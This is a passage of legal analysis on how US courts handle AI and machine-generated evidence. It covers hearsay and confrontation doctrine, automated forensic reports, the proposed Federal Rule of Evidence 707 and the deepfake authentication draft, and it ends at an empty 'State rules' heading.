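Interpretability researchers examine the numerical activity inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs. Lindsey and colleagues used this approach to discover how their model had really done the sum. Researchers look for a pattern of activity that seems to represent something, such as the last digit of a sum, and then strengthen or suppress it. If the output changes as they predicted, they have evidence that the pattern helped to produce it, and this evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account.

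The same method can test that account. Šekrst cites Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that large models described their own minds differently after researchers removed an internal pattern associated with safety training. This is good evidence that the original descriptions depended partly on that training.

An interpretability expert might in principle be able to show a court that one detail in a prompt, such as a defendant's address, had pushed the model towards a particular answer. Reading source code often can't explain a specific output in this way. The expert who reviewed the code of New Jersey's breath analyzer, for example, could not tie any of its errors to the reading in the case at hand.

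In most cases, the methods are not yet ready to be relied on as evidence. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that theirs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a successful analysis captured only part of what the model was doing. Šekrst complains that researchers routinely apply conclusions from small models to far larger ones. An expert would also need access to the model's internal values, which the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish. An outside expert could analyze an openly published model without permission, but would still have to persuade a judge that the method was reliable.

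## Do the rules on hearsay and confrontation reach machines?

Two US rules push a party that relies on a person's out-of-court claim to bring that person in for questioning. The hearsay rule applies to both sides in civil and criminal cases. The confrontation right protects only people accused of crimes, but it is part of the Constitution, so ordinary rules of evidence can't override it. Courts have mostly held that machine output falls outside both rules, so a party can often use it without offering anyone for cross-examination. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the confrontation right covers fully automated evidence, and scholars disagree about how the Court should rule.

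### Why the word "person" matters

Under Federal Rule 801, a statement has to come from a person, whom the rule calls the declarant. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), prosecutors used the results of a blood test without calling the technicians who had run it. The appeals court held that "the raw data generated by the machines do not constitute 'statements'" and that the machines were not declarants (Coleman, *Human Confrontation*, 2026). On that reasoning, the defendant had nobody to confront. The judges thought authentication could deal with any doubts about the machines.

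*United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the case about the labelled tack on Google Earth, rests on the same logic. That logic fits the wording of the hearsay rule but has little to do with the risk of error, since a court following it can exclude a tack that a careful officer placed by hand and admit one that a faulty program placed.

The wording of Rule 801 also does not settle the confrontation question, though these courts assumed it did. The rule defines hearsay. The Sixth Amendment gives an accused person the right to confront "the witnesses against him" without defining "witness." Coleman points out that the Constitution controls the evidence rules. A court that finds no statement under Rule 801 therefore still has to explain why there is no witness under the Sixth Amendment.

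### The cases about absent analysts

Until 2004, prosecutors could use an absent witness's statement if a judge found it reliable enough. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Crawford v. Washington*. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan explained that the Constitution requires testimony's reliability to be assessed in a particular way, by "testing in the crucible of cross-examination".

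The Court's main historical example in *Crawford* was Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason. Lord Cobham, his alleged accomplice, had implicated him in a private examination and a letter, and officials read both to the jury. Raleigh suspected that Cobham would take back the accusation, so he demanded, "Call my accuser before my face". The judges refused, and the jury convicted him.

*Crawford* applies the confrontation right only to testimonial statements. The Court has since used a statement's primary purpose to decide whether it is testimonial, so the right usually doesn't cover a call for help during an emergency but does cover an account given to help convict someone.

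The Court next considered forensic reports in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), where prosecutors had used sworn certificates instead of witnesses to prove that a powder was cocaine. The Court rejected the state's argument that neutral scientific testing deserved a different rule. Analysts can make mistakes or manipulate results, it reasoned, and a defence lawyer could ask them which tests they had run and whether they had the skill to interpret the results.

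In *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011), the analyst who had measured a driver's blood alcohol was on unpaid leave by the time of trial. The state called a colleague who knew the method but had not watched the test. It also argued that the machine was the "true accuser" and the analyst only a scribe. The Court rejected both the substitute witness and the argument. Besides the machine's result, the analyst had certified that the sample arrived intact, that he had tested the right one and that he had followed the protocol. His colleague could not usefully be questioned about these claims, or about whether misconduct explained the leave.

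Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, noting that the Court had not decided whether a state could introduce "raw data generated by a machine" together with an expert's testimony. Lower courts have disagreed about that question since. All of these cases protect a defendant's chance to ask about an analyst's work, but they don't settle what happens when no analyst did the work.

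### Who accused John Wakefield?

*Wakefield*, the New York case on TrueAllele, came close to that situation. In April 2010, someone strangled a man in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord. The state laboratory's traditional analysis of DNA from the back of his collar put the chance that an unrelated person would fit the mixture at 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion for the same sample.

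John Wakefield's lawyers argued that the source code of the program TrueAllele was the witness against him. The trial judge asked how anyone could cross-examine a computer program. The lawyers answered that their experts would read the code, after which the lawyers would question Mark Perlin, the program's developer, about what the experts found. The plan was sensible, but the judge treated it as a request for documents and denied it.

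Chief Judge DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, held for New York's highest court that the TrueAllele report was testimonial because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request for a pending case. But she rejected the argument that the code was the declarant, since it "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". Perlin and the laboratory analyst had both testified, which satisfied the right to confrontation. The defence also argued that it needed the code to question Perlin, but she held that it had not properly preserved this argument and had never filed a motion showing a particular need for the code.

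The fact that nobody can cross-examine a machine is, by itself, a weak reason to conclude that it made no statement. Nobody can cross-examine a dead person either, and courts treat that as a reason to worry about the dead person's statement, not as proof that nobody made one. Perlin's testimony makes the result easier to defend because he knew more about TrueAllele than anyone else, though he had also founded the company that sold it.

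The intermediate court had been more cautious. According to the extract in the New York Appellate Digest (2019), it described the result as "distributed cognition between technology and humans" and left open the possibility that some AI system could be a declarant in another case. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed with the highest court's result but not its reasoning, wrote that TrueAllele eliminated "all but the most rudimentary of human participation". She would have required independent experts to have access to the code before a court admitted the results, but she considered the other evidence of guilt overwhelming. *Wakefield* was also a poor test of the argument, because the defence's own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the collar and the cord and suggested only that it might have got there indirectly.

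### What *Smith v. Arizona* forbids

In December 2019, police searching a property in Yuma County, Arizona, found Jason Smith in a shed with what looked like a large quantity of drugs. An analyst named Elizabeth Rast tested eight items and recorded the work in notes and a signed report. She left the laboratory before the trial, so prosecutors called Greggory Longoni instead. They told the court that he would give an independent opinion, which they expected to match hers.

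Longoni had played no part in the testing. He went through Rast's records item by item, told the jury which tests she had run and that she had followed the laboratory's procedures, and then gave his opinion. Arizona argued that the prosecution was not offering Rast's records as true, only to show the basis for that opinion. Kagan rejected this argument because Longoni's opinion would have been worthless if Rast had invented her results, so the jury could rely on it only if it believed her records. If her statements were also testimonial, Smith had a right to question her.

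All nine justices agreed to set aside the Arizona court's judgment, but they disagreed about how broad the ruling should be. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by the Chief Justice, called the ruling a "crippling wound on modern evidence law" because it would push experts back towards answering long hypothetical questions. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Sixth Amendment Leading Case* credited the majority with commonsense reasoning.

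The Court did not decide whether Rast's records were testimonial. Kagan suggested that some laboratory records might not be, such as those an analyst writes mainly to satisfy an accreditation body. Justice Clarence Thomas would ask whether a statement was formal, like an affidavit, and Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that a statement's purpose should matter at all. This disagreement could decide a future case about machines, because an automated printout might be too informal to be testimonial under Thomas's approach, although he would also cover informal statements that prosecutors use to evade the right to confrontation.

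Lower courts have split over whether an expert who didn't run a test may draw a fresh conclusion from the instrument's data. *SJC curtails substitution of forensic expert witnesses* (2025) describes how the highest court in Massachusetts answered that question in *Gordon*. Justice Dalila Wendlandt wrote for the majority that *Smith* had rejected opinions based only on an absent analyst's notes, report and raw data. Two of her colleagues agreed that the conviction could not stand but thought she had gone too far, because in their view an expert who independently reviews machine data and reaches her own conclusion is not repeating anyone else's.

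North Carolina had taken that view before *Smith*. Denning's *Smith v. Arizona and So Many Unanswered Questions* describes a 2013 ruling that raw machine data is neither hearsay nor testimonial because no person made the statement. In *Wise* (2026), an appeals court again let an expert rely on data from toxicology tests she had not performed. But the UNC School of Government's *Considering Recent Confrontation Clause Cases from the Court of Appeals* finds the state's recent decisions arguably inconsistent with each other, in ways the facts don't easily explain.

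The two Massachusetts justices are right that an instrument's data differs from an analyst's opinion, but the data doesn't show whose blood was in the tube. An expert who testifies that the defendant's blood contained a drug also relies on whoever labelled the sample, prepared it and loaded it into the machine. The New Mexico Court of Appeals considered a case involving similar reliance in *State v. Gabaldon* (2026). One week after *Smith*, prosecutors had asked permission for a DNA analyst to give her own conclusions from machine data, although other technicians had prepared and loaded the samples.

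One workable compromise would let the expert interpret the data but require live testimony about how the sample was handled. That could mean calling several people, a difficulty that *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams* (Sharp, 2026) discusses. A laboratory could avoid this difficulty by automating the handling. If a robot scans the labels, moves the samples and records each step, no technician makes the claims that *Smith* lets a defendant challenge. That laboratory might then have less trouble in court than one that relied on a human analyst who later left, as Rast did.

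### A DNA report with no analyst

Coleman opens with a hypothetical laboratory of this kind. Robots collect DNA at the scene of a triple homicide, and drones fly the samples to an automated laboratory. An AI system returns a match with someone in a criminal database, and a large language model writes the report. The prosecution offers the report at trial and asks whom the defendant could confront.

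Under the reasoning in *Washington*, the answer is nobody, because no person made a statement. *Wakefield* is harder to apply. The report would still be testimonial, since its purpose is to help convict someone, but the New York court relied on an analyst having set the program's parameters and on Perlin being able to answer questions. In an earlier case, the same court refused to "indulge in the science fiction that DNA evidence is merely machine-generated", but the report here would be merely machine-generated.

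### Treating AI output as hearsay

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin would close the gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that courts would exclude them unless an exception applied. The abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), points to an odd result of the present rules. A police officer generally can't testify that a neighbour identified the defendant as the culprit, but no rule squarely prevents the officer from testifying that ChatGPT did.

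Applying hearsay rules to AI outputs is attractive because judges and lawyers already use them to handle claims from people, whose minds courts can't inspect either. The rules would protect civil litigants as well as criminal defendants, and would make the party relying on an AI's answer justify using it. The existing exceptions could also help courts decide which outputs to admit. One exception admits market quotations and similar compilations that people in a trade generally rely on, which might cover an automated price index but not a chatbot's opinion about a murder.

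The automated DNA report would not easily fit a hearsay exception. The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz* that the business records exception does not cover records that a laboratory produces for use at trial. That leaves the catch-all exception in Federal Rule 807, which requires sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. To decide whether the report met that standard, a judge would need to know how the system had performed in validation studies. Under Bellin's approach, the judge would therefore still have to assess reliability, but the report would be excluded by default.

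The federal committee that drafts the evidence rules doubts that the hearsay rule fits AI output. Its chair, Furman (2026), explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the law's remedy for hearsay is to question the source, which nobody can do with an AI process. This logic has the same flaw as the reasoning in *Wakefield*, because the hearsay rule covers plenty of people who can no longer testify. But Furman does identify a real difference, since the threat of exclusion encourages a party to bring a human source to court and can't do so with an AI. Whether AI output is admitted would therefore depend entirely on the exceptions.

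Lawmakers wrote most of those exceptions with people in mind. A Pace University advocacy blog gives the example of the excited utterance exception, which admits what someone blurts out after a shock because the stress leaves little chance to make something up. That reasoning doesn't fit AI systems, which don't get startled. This doesn't defeat Bellin's idea, since a court could find that the exception doesn't apply. A bigger difficulty is deciding which programs count as AI. TrueAllele's code consists of rules that people wrote, so a definition written for chatbots could easily exclude it.

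### Do algorithms testify at all?

Coleman cites the law professor Sherman Clark's *Confronting Algorithms* (2024) for the view that it would be a "mistake" to define what algorithms do as testimony. There is a good case for this view, because to testify is to take responsibility for a claim. A program can't swear to a claim, lie about it, feel ashamed of it or take it back, as a witness can. Calling a program's output testimony may also make it easier for the people who decided to rely on it to avoid responsibility.

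On this view, the DNA report is an exhibit, like a bloodstained glove. The prosecution would still have to show what it was and satisfy whatever reliability test applied, and the defence could challenge it with its own experts. But the defendant would have no constitutional right to question anyone about it.

But unlike a physical exhibit such as a glove, the automated report contains the same claim an analyst would make, in the same form and for the same purpose. If an analyst had typed the sentence declaring a match, *Melendez-Diaz* would require that analyst to appear. Treating the report as an exhibit also rewards police and prosecutors for removing people from the process, even if they automate only to save money. And it leaves the defendant with a judge's assessment of reliability, which the Court in *Crawford* held was not enough for human accusers.

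### Access to the machine

In a 2019 assault trial in Pennsylvania, prosecutors used a report from ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection program, to show that Angelo Weeden had fired twice at a particular place and time. A state appeals court held that Weeden couldn't cross-examine the report's declarant, because a computer system had generated the report and it had no single author. The court also found that the report's main purpose was not to serve as evidence, which would have defeated his confrontation claim on its own.

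Welton (2024) objects in *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* that questioning a witness is only one way to confront an accusation. The court could have given Weeden ShotSpotter's error rates or let him call its programmers as witnesses. He would have had grounds to challenge the program, since one Massachusetts police station had reported that it worked less than half the time.

The information the defence should get would depend on the technology. ShotSpotter uses machine learning, so its source code might explain little about a particular alert, and error rates would be more useful. If people wrote the software's rules, the code may be exactly what the defence needs. Welton also proposes letting defendants experiment with a machine, for example by giving it inputs whose correct answers they already know.

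The automated DNA report would need several of these. Defence experts could read the code for the statistical calculation, ask for error rates for any learned component and inspect the robots' logs. They could also run DNA from known people through the whole system. This would probably reveal more about the report's accuracy than questioning any available witness.

Whether the Constitution requires access to the machine is less clear. Coleman notes that the Sixth Amendment uses the word "confronted", not "contested", and a defendant with a copy of some code has not come face to face with anyone. Access also shifts the work to the defence. In *Smith*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that a defendant's power to summon an absent analyst doesn't satisfy the confrontation right, because presenting the witnesses is the prosecution's job. These are reasons to doubt that access can replace a witness,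 but not reasons to refuse it in addition to a witness. Welton argues that legislatures should act if judges won't.

### The proximate witness

Coleman reaches the opposite conclusion, that only a human being can satisfy the confrontation right. If an automated statement is testimonial, the prosecution would have to produce a "proximate witness", the closest suitable person or people, or lose the evidence. Courts would choose that person by considering four things:

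- **Involvement:** what the person did in creating or running the system, or in the particular case
- **Knowledge:** whether they can answer questions about how the system works and how often it errs
- **Representativeness:** how much of the whole process they can speak for
- **Responsibility:** whether they answer for the system, the people who run it or the result.

For the automated DNA report, this could mean having an analyst check the language model's draft and either reject it or adopt it as the laboratory's own work. The analyst would need enough time, information and authority to overrule the system, and would then testify. A signature without a real check would not be enough. For the drone that carried the samples, the best witness might be an engineer, since having someone watch it fly would accomplish little.

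Coleman's argument rests partly on accuracy, since jurors can observe a person and most defendants would understand a person's explanation better than source code. But Coleman gives dignity at least as much weight. Even if machines became perfectly reliable, an accused person would still be entitled to have a human acknowledge them and either repeat the accusation to their face and take responsibility for it, or disavow it.

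This looks a lot like the substitute witness that the Court rejected in *Bullcoming* and *Smith*. Coleman answers that a substitute takes the place of someone better, whereas a proximate witness is the best person available. That is a fair reading of the cases, but it fits less well with Raleigh's trial, on which the argument from dignity relies. Raleigh asked to face Cobham, not just any human being, because Cobham knew whether the accusation was true and might withdraw it. Even a courteous court official who had studied Cobham's letter would have been a poor replacement, and a worse one if he couldn't say why Cobham had written it.

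### Is the witness more than a face?

If the analyst who adopted the DNA report can't explain how the AI system found the match, the value of the testimony depends on what else the analyst knows.

At one extreme, the witness in the federal committee's example "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. This person can give useful testimony, but only about the input, such as which photograph they entered and whether anyone told them whom to expect. When robots also collect and load the samples, no one can testify even to those facts.

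Courts already reject testimony from some witnesses who know too little about a human laboratory's work. Accurso, in *New York Court of Appeals Reverses Conviction Because Testifying Criminalist Not Shown*, describes a robbery case in which prosecutors had not shown that their DNA witness took enough part in the final step, which generates the profile. A court applying that standard to the automated laboratory would find that nobody took part in that step.

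Coleman suggests that a defendant gains something even from a witness who has to admit ignorance in front of the jury. The Court has accepted witnesses with partial memory loss, reasoning that the Constitution guarantees an opportunity for effective cross-examination, not a perfect one. A juror who hears "I don't know" several times may indeed trust the number less. But a calm professional testifying about the number may also make it look better tested than it is, and Coleman accepts that people often defer too much to automated systems.

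Police dogs are a more encouraging comparison, because they show that a person can give useful testimony about a source's record without understanding how the source works. Roth groups animals with machines as sources whose flaws cross-examination can't expose. Courts generally treat the handler as the witness, not the dog. No handler can explain how a dog distinguishes two scents, but a good handler can describe the dog's training, how often it has been wrong and what it does when unsure.

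A defence lawyer who knows nothing about the software could still ask the reviewing analyst how many reports they have checked, how many they have rejected and why. If the analyst has rejected 40 out of 5,000 and can explain each decision, their approval of this report is some evidence that it is reliable. If they have never rejected one, either the system has been right every time or nobody has been checking properly, and the analyst may be unable to say which.

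An analyst needs information from outside the system to have a good reason for rejecting its report. Coleman lists retesting as a possible supplement to the proximate witness, but it may be more important than that. An analyst who has retested part of the sample by another method can swear to what they did and found. An analyst who has only read the language model's draft is in much the same position as Longoni with Rast's notes.

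## Should AI output meet the standard set for expert witnesses?

The hearsay rule and the confrontation right both depend on finding a person to question. Rule 702, the US standard for expert witnesses, also requires the judge to examine how the witness reached a conclusion. For more than three years, the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered applying that standard to AI output that no expert presents. The resulting proposal, Rule 707, came out for public comment in August 2025. The committee rewrote it in May 2026, but neither version has become law.

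### How an output can avoid the standard

Under Rule 702, an expert can testify only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, and that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Rule-makers wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury. When an expert relies on an AI system, the judge also has to consider whether the system is reliable.

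Suppose a facial recognition program matches a man in a shop's security video to a driving-licence photograph. Rule 702 applies if prosecutors present the match through a computer scientist, but it may not apply if they present it through the police officer who uploaded the picture and printed the result, because the officer is only reporting what appeared on the screen. Prosecutors could therefore face a stricter test if they call the witness who knows more about the program.

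The officer would still have to authenticate the printout. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this with evidence that describes a process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". Despite that wording, the threshold is much lower than under Rule 702. The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find the process accurate, even if the judge is unconvinced. The officer's testimony that the program had worked well in earlier cases might be enough.

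Prosecutors may not even need the officer, because Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person authenticate the output of an electronic process with a written certificate instead of live testimony. Its drafters noted that the other side can still object that the information is unreliable, but the rule gives the judge no standard for deciding that objection.

Some lawyers think the existing rules already close this gap. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called Rule 707 redundant. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that require specialised knowledge, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. A careful judge could probably use either rule to exclude the officer's printout. But Rule 701 doesn't clearly apply, because the officer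 is repeating the program's conclusion rather than giving an opinion, and Rule 403 favours admitting evidence in close cases. Jeffrey Bellin, who would treat AI output as hearsay instead, thinks the current rules can handle most AI evidence, according to his abstract on Legal Theory Blog. But he agrees that they leave a gap when a witness who isn't an expert reports what an AI concluded.

### The first version and its critics

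In November 2024, the committee agreed to start drafting a rule on AI evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a program's conclusions about DNA samples as an example of what the new rule might cover. The committee decided against amending Rule 702, which had changed only a year earlier and applies to all experts. In May 2025 it voted 8 to 1 to seek public comment on a separate rule, according to PYMNTS.

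The published version of Rule 707 applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a person. According to National Law Review's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards*, the output would have to meet the same standard as expert testimony. The rule exempted "simple scientific instruments".

No comments had arrived by early November 2025, but the committee eventually received more than 70 and held two hearings, according to its agenda book for May 2026 (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule, arguing in its *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* that AI output often does the same job as expert testimony and should therefore be as reliable. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association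 told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Other commenters replied that there was no problem to solve yet and the committee should wait to see how AI developed. The small number of published rulings gives this view some support. But if an officer reports a match and the defence doesn't object, the judge has no reason to write a ruling about it. If the defendant pleads guilty, there is no trial. The shortage of rulings could therefore mean that the problem is rare or that nobody is raising it.

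Critics also objected that the rule might backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, applauded the rule's goals but argued that its wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Several critics feared that a rule on offering AI output without an expert would lead more lawyers to try it. Andrea Roth replied in a letter to the committee that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Roth is right about the current law, but a lawyer who now hires an expert to be safe might still stop if a rule set out a clear way to do without one. Whether many would do so depends on how hard it is to satisfy the rule without an expert, which the committee later changed.

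Borrowing wording meant for people also caused a problem. In his testimony for the January 2026 hearing, Thomas Allman complained that each reader would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit machines (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). In the face match, for example, the "sufficient facts or data" could be the photographs used to train the program, the picture the officer uploaded, or both. The "methods" could be the training procedure that the developers wrote or the comparison that the trained model learned to make.

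Separate standards for machines would solve this problem but create another, because the same program would have to pass one test if an expert presented its output and a different one if an officer did. The committee kept Rule 702's standards and explained in the accompanying note how they apply to AI.

### The revised draft

The May 2026 draft, which Furman set out in a report to the committee's parent body, applies when a party offers a "product of artificial intelligence" without an expert and Rule 702 would apply to a witness who gave the same conclusion. The party must show that the output meets Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony.

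Under the next clause, which contains the most important change, a party ordinarily has to meet these requirements by providing an expert who can explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the court may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low rate of error. The clause was a compromise between commenters who wanted to require an expert every time and others who thought good test results could be enough. Some of the second group expected that future AI might be able to validate itself, which would make a strict requirement obsolete.

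It also addresses the concern that Rule 707 would encourage lawyers to do without experts, since they would usually still need one. But the expert's job is to persuade the judge that the evidence is admissible. The drafters acknowledged that once the judge has agreed, the party could present the output at trial without calling the expert. The jury might then hear only from the officer who ran the program, and miss any detailed questioning about its weaknesses that took place before the judge.

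The drafters recognised that jurors can weigh an expert's answers under cross-examination but have no equivalent for AI output. They suggested that the other side could offer its own expert and data, or show that the system had given inconsistent results. They also wanted judges to consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Such an instruction is sensible and easy to give, but jurors would learn nothing from it about the particular machine. It would be simpler to require the party offering the output to call the expert at trial whenever the other side asks.

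The draft also requires reasonable notice before trial, with flexible timing, so that the other side has a fair opportunity to respond. Notice matters most to a defendant who would otherwise first learn about a program when an officer mentions it. But it helps only if the defendant can find and pay for someone to examine the program.

Another clause exempts facts subject to judicial notice, which a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them. For instance, a judge wouldn't need an expert to accept a calendar program's answer that March 1, 2024 was a Friday.

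The last clause uses the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress adopted in a 2020 law, which is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The committee changed "machine-generated" to "artificial intelligence" because most commenters thought the first term too broad, but the definition may not be much narrower. It doesn't require the system to have learned from data, so it could easily cover TrueAllele, whose rules people wrote. A breath analyzer might count as making a prediction because it estimates blood alcohol, and the revised draft no longer has an exemption for simple instruments. But a lawyer could argue that a program that only reports a match doesn't influence any environment until someone acts on it.

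Roth suggested replacing "machine-generated evidence" with "computer-generated conclusions". This seems better because a judge can apply it by reading the output, even if the judge cannot find out how the program works. It would cover a DNA program and a chatbot equally. A court would still have to decide where a measurement ends and a conclusion begins, but the breath-test cases show that this line is hard to draw under any definition.

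### When nobody can explain the result

The drafters wrote that if nobody can explain how an AI process reached its result, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. They thought this could happen because a machine "has developed the ability to program itself". That is a slightly misleading description of how developers train a model, but a court faces the same difficulty.

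One comparison is to testimony from experts who rely mainly on experience. A detective who has investigated drug dealing for twenty years may be able to tell a jury what a coded phrase means. Under the notes to Rule 702, the detective has to do more than cite those twenty years, and must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion, why it is a good enough basis for it, and how it applies to the facts. A learned model's training data is a kind of experience too, but the model can't give a trustworthy account of how that data led to a particular answer.

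The draft also lets a party offer such a model's output by calling an expert to explain how developers trained it and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The expert then explains why people have good reason to trust the model's answers in general, rather than why it reached this one. Courts accepted breath analyzers on a similar basis, although those are much easier to test.

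How strict this would be depends on what counts as a low rate of error, and the draft sets no figure. A court that demanded tests under conditions close to those of the case would exclude much AI output. But nearly every company that sells a forensic product can cite some study of the product's accuracy. If a court accepted any respectable study, the rule against unexplainable systems would become a paperwork requirement, and developers would have little reason to build systems that people can understand. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what a validation study can prove.

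To help judges decide, the drafters listed several questions:

- Is the training data representative of the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does the system keep or delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can they and the other side get access to it, for instance through research licences?
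- Has the other side received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose?

TrueAllele's maker refused to grant Berkeley researchers a research licence. Under the draft, such a refusal would count against a program's results but wouldn't automatically exclude them.

### A face match under the draft

A facial recognition program typically converts a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for every photograph in a database. It then ranks the most similar faces and gives each a score. Because the program learned the conversion from examples, the people who built it may be unable to say which features produced a particular score.

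Suppose prosecutors want the officer from the earlier example to tell the jury that the program matched the defendant. They might first argue, though weakly, that Rule 707 doesn't apply because anyone can say that two photographs look alike without giving expert testimony. No ordinary witness could compare one face with millions of others and put a number on the similarity, and the committee itself used facial recognition to illustrate the gap it wanted to fill.

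If the rule applies, prosecutors have to give notice, and the officer's testimony alone won't be enough. The officer can say which frame of the video they uploaded, whether they sharpened or cropped it, and what appeared on the screen. Prosecutors would also need someone who can explain the program, probably an engineer from the company or an outside scientist. Because the program is a learned model, that person would have to describe its training and show that it rarely makes mistakes.

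The defence could then ask whether the training photographs included enough people of the defendant's age and ethnicity, and whether anyone had tested the program on pictures like this one, perhaps taken from above in poor light. A study that used only passport photographs would reveal little about the program's accuracy on such a picture. The full list of candidates matters too, because the defendant's match is much weaker evidence if the next person on the list scored almost as high. If the officer saved only the top result, nobody can check this without running the search again.

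The error rate also has to fit the way the officer used the program. Suppose it wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. A search of five million photographs would produce about five false matches on average. If the culprit is in the database and the program finds him as well, only one of the six matches is right, and the officer needs some other reason to choose among them. If he isn't in the database, every match is wrong. An expert who gave the judge only the one-in-a-million rate would be accurate about a single comparison but would not be telling the judge how likely a match from this search is to be wrong.

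Prosecutors could avoid much of this by not mentioning the program. The officer might show the driving-licence photograph to the shop's cashier, who identifies the defendant and testifies to that at trial. The evidence is then eyewitness testimony, so Rule 707 doesn't apply. But the program selected the defendant from millions of people because he looks like the man in the video, so if it picked an innocent man, he would probably look familiar to the cashier too. The defence needs to know about the search to make this point, but the draft's notice clause requires prosecutors to disclose AI output only if they plan to offer it as evidence.

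The rule would also have no effect on many decisions outside the trial. Except for those on privilege, the federal evidence rules don't apply when a judge issues an arrest warrant or sentences someone. A mistaken match could still lead to an arrest, and a risk score could affect a sentence, without anyone having to show that the program was reliable.

### Fabricated evidence

Rule 707 concerns output that everyone knows came from AI. The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), for cases in which one side claims that the other's evidence is a deepfake. Suppose prosecutors have a recording in which the defendant seems to plan a robbery. At present, a witness who recognises the voice is usually enough to authenticate the recording. Under the draft, a defendant who claims that someone made it with generative AI would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Prosecutors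 would then have to convince the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic. That witness ordinarily wouldn't be enough, because a good fake would fool them too.

This is a fair way to prevent people from calling every inconvenient recording a fake. But the evidence a defendant needs may be in the original file, which the prosecution or its witness often holds. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge. The list partly addresses this problem because it includes a missing original, along with facts such as inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the record of who had the file. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight in the recording itself.

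The committee is holding its draft of Rule 901(c) in reserve, partly because of a survey that the Federal Judicial Center ran in January 2026. Of the 931 federal judges who replied (45 percent of those asked), only 15 said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it once. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed, and it left out state courts, where family disputes may be a more common source of fabricated images. One judge recalled a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated audiovisual material had led to an indictment, although nobody has established that AI produced the material. The survey's result is a reasonable argument for waiting on Rule 901(c) but a poor one for waiting on Rule 707, because the judges were reporting claims of forgery, not openly AI-generated conclusions.

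### Why the project stalled

At its May 7, 2026, meeting, the committee decided that the revised Rule 707 would need a new round of public comment, but held off so that technology experts and lawyers could first examine both drafts that autumn. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, described this in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as a chance to decide whether either rule was necessary. If so, LCJ wanted rules that would stay workable for companies as the technology changed.

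The committee met in Boston on October 15 and began with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee that AI images keep improving and that she didn't expect a scientific method for detecting them in the future. If she is right, the first step of Rule 901(c) will become harder to satisfy, because a good fake will contain no visible sign of how someone made it.

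The meeting did not revive the project. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" it. The reasons included the burden on lawyers, the difficulty of defining AI and the slow pace of rule-making compared with the technology. The burden is a concern for defendants as well as companies. In *Puloka*, for example, the defence offered an AI-enhanced video, and a poor defendant might find it harder than a prosecutor would to pay for an expert.

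The slow pace of rulemaking is a less convincing reason to stop. A new federal rule has to pass through the committee, its parent body, the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court before it goes to Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version of Rule 707 could take effect for more than three years, and each postponement adds to that wait. A rule tied to today's technology could well be out of date by then, but most of the draft isn't tied to it. Its requirements about data, testing and fit with the case would make sense for almost any program. The definition of AI is the part most likely to become outdated, and Roth's wording would remove the need for it.

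A federal judge can already ask the draft's questions. Rule 702 supports them when an expert presents the output, and a judge could use Rule 403 to ask many of them when an officer presents it. Without a new rule, though, the protection depends on a lawyer knowing to object and a judge being willing to look beyond authentication.

### State rules

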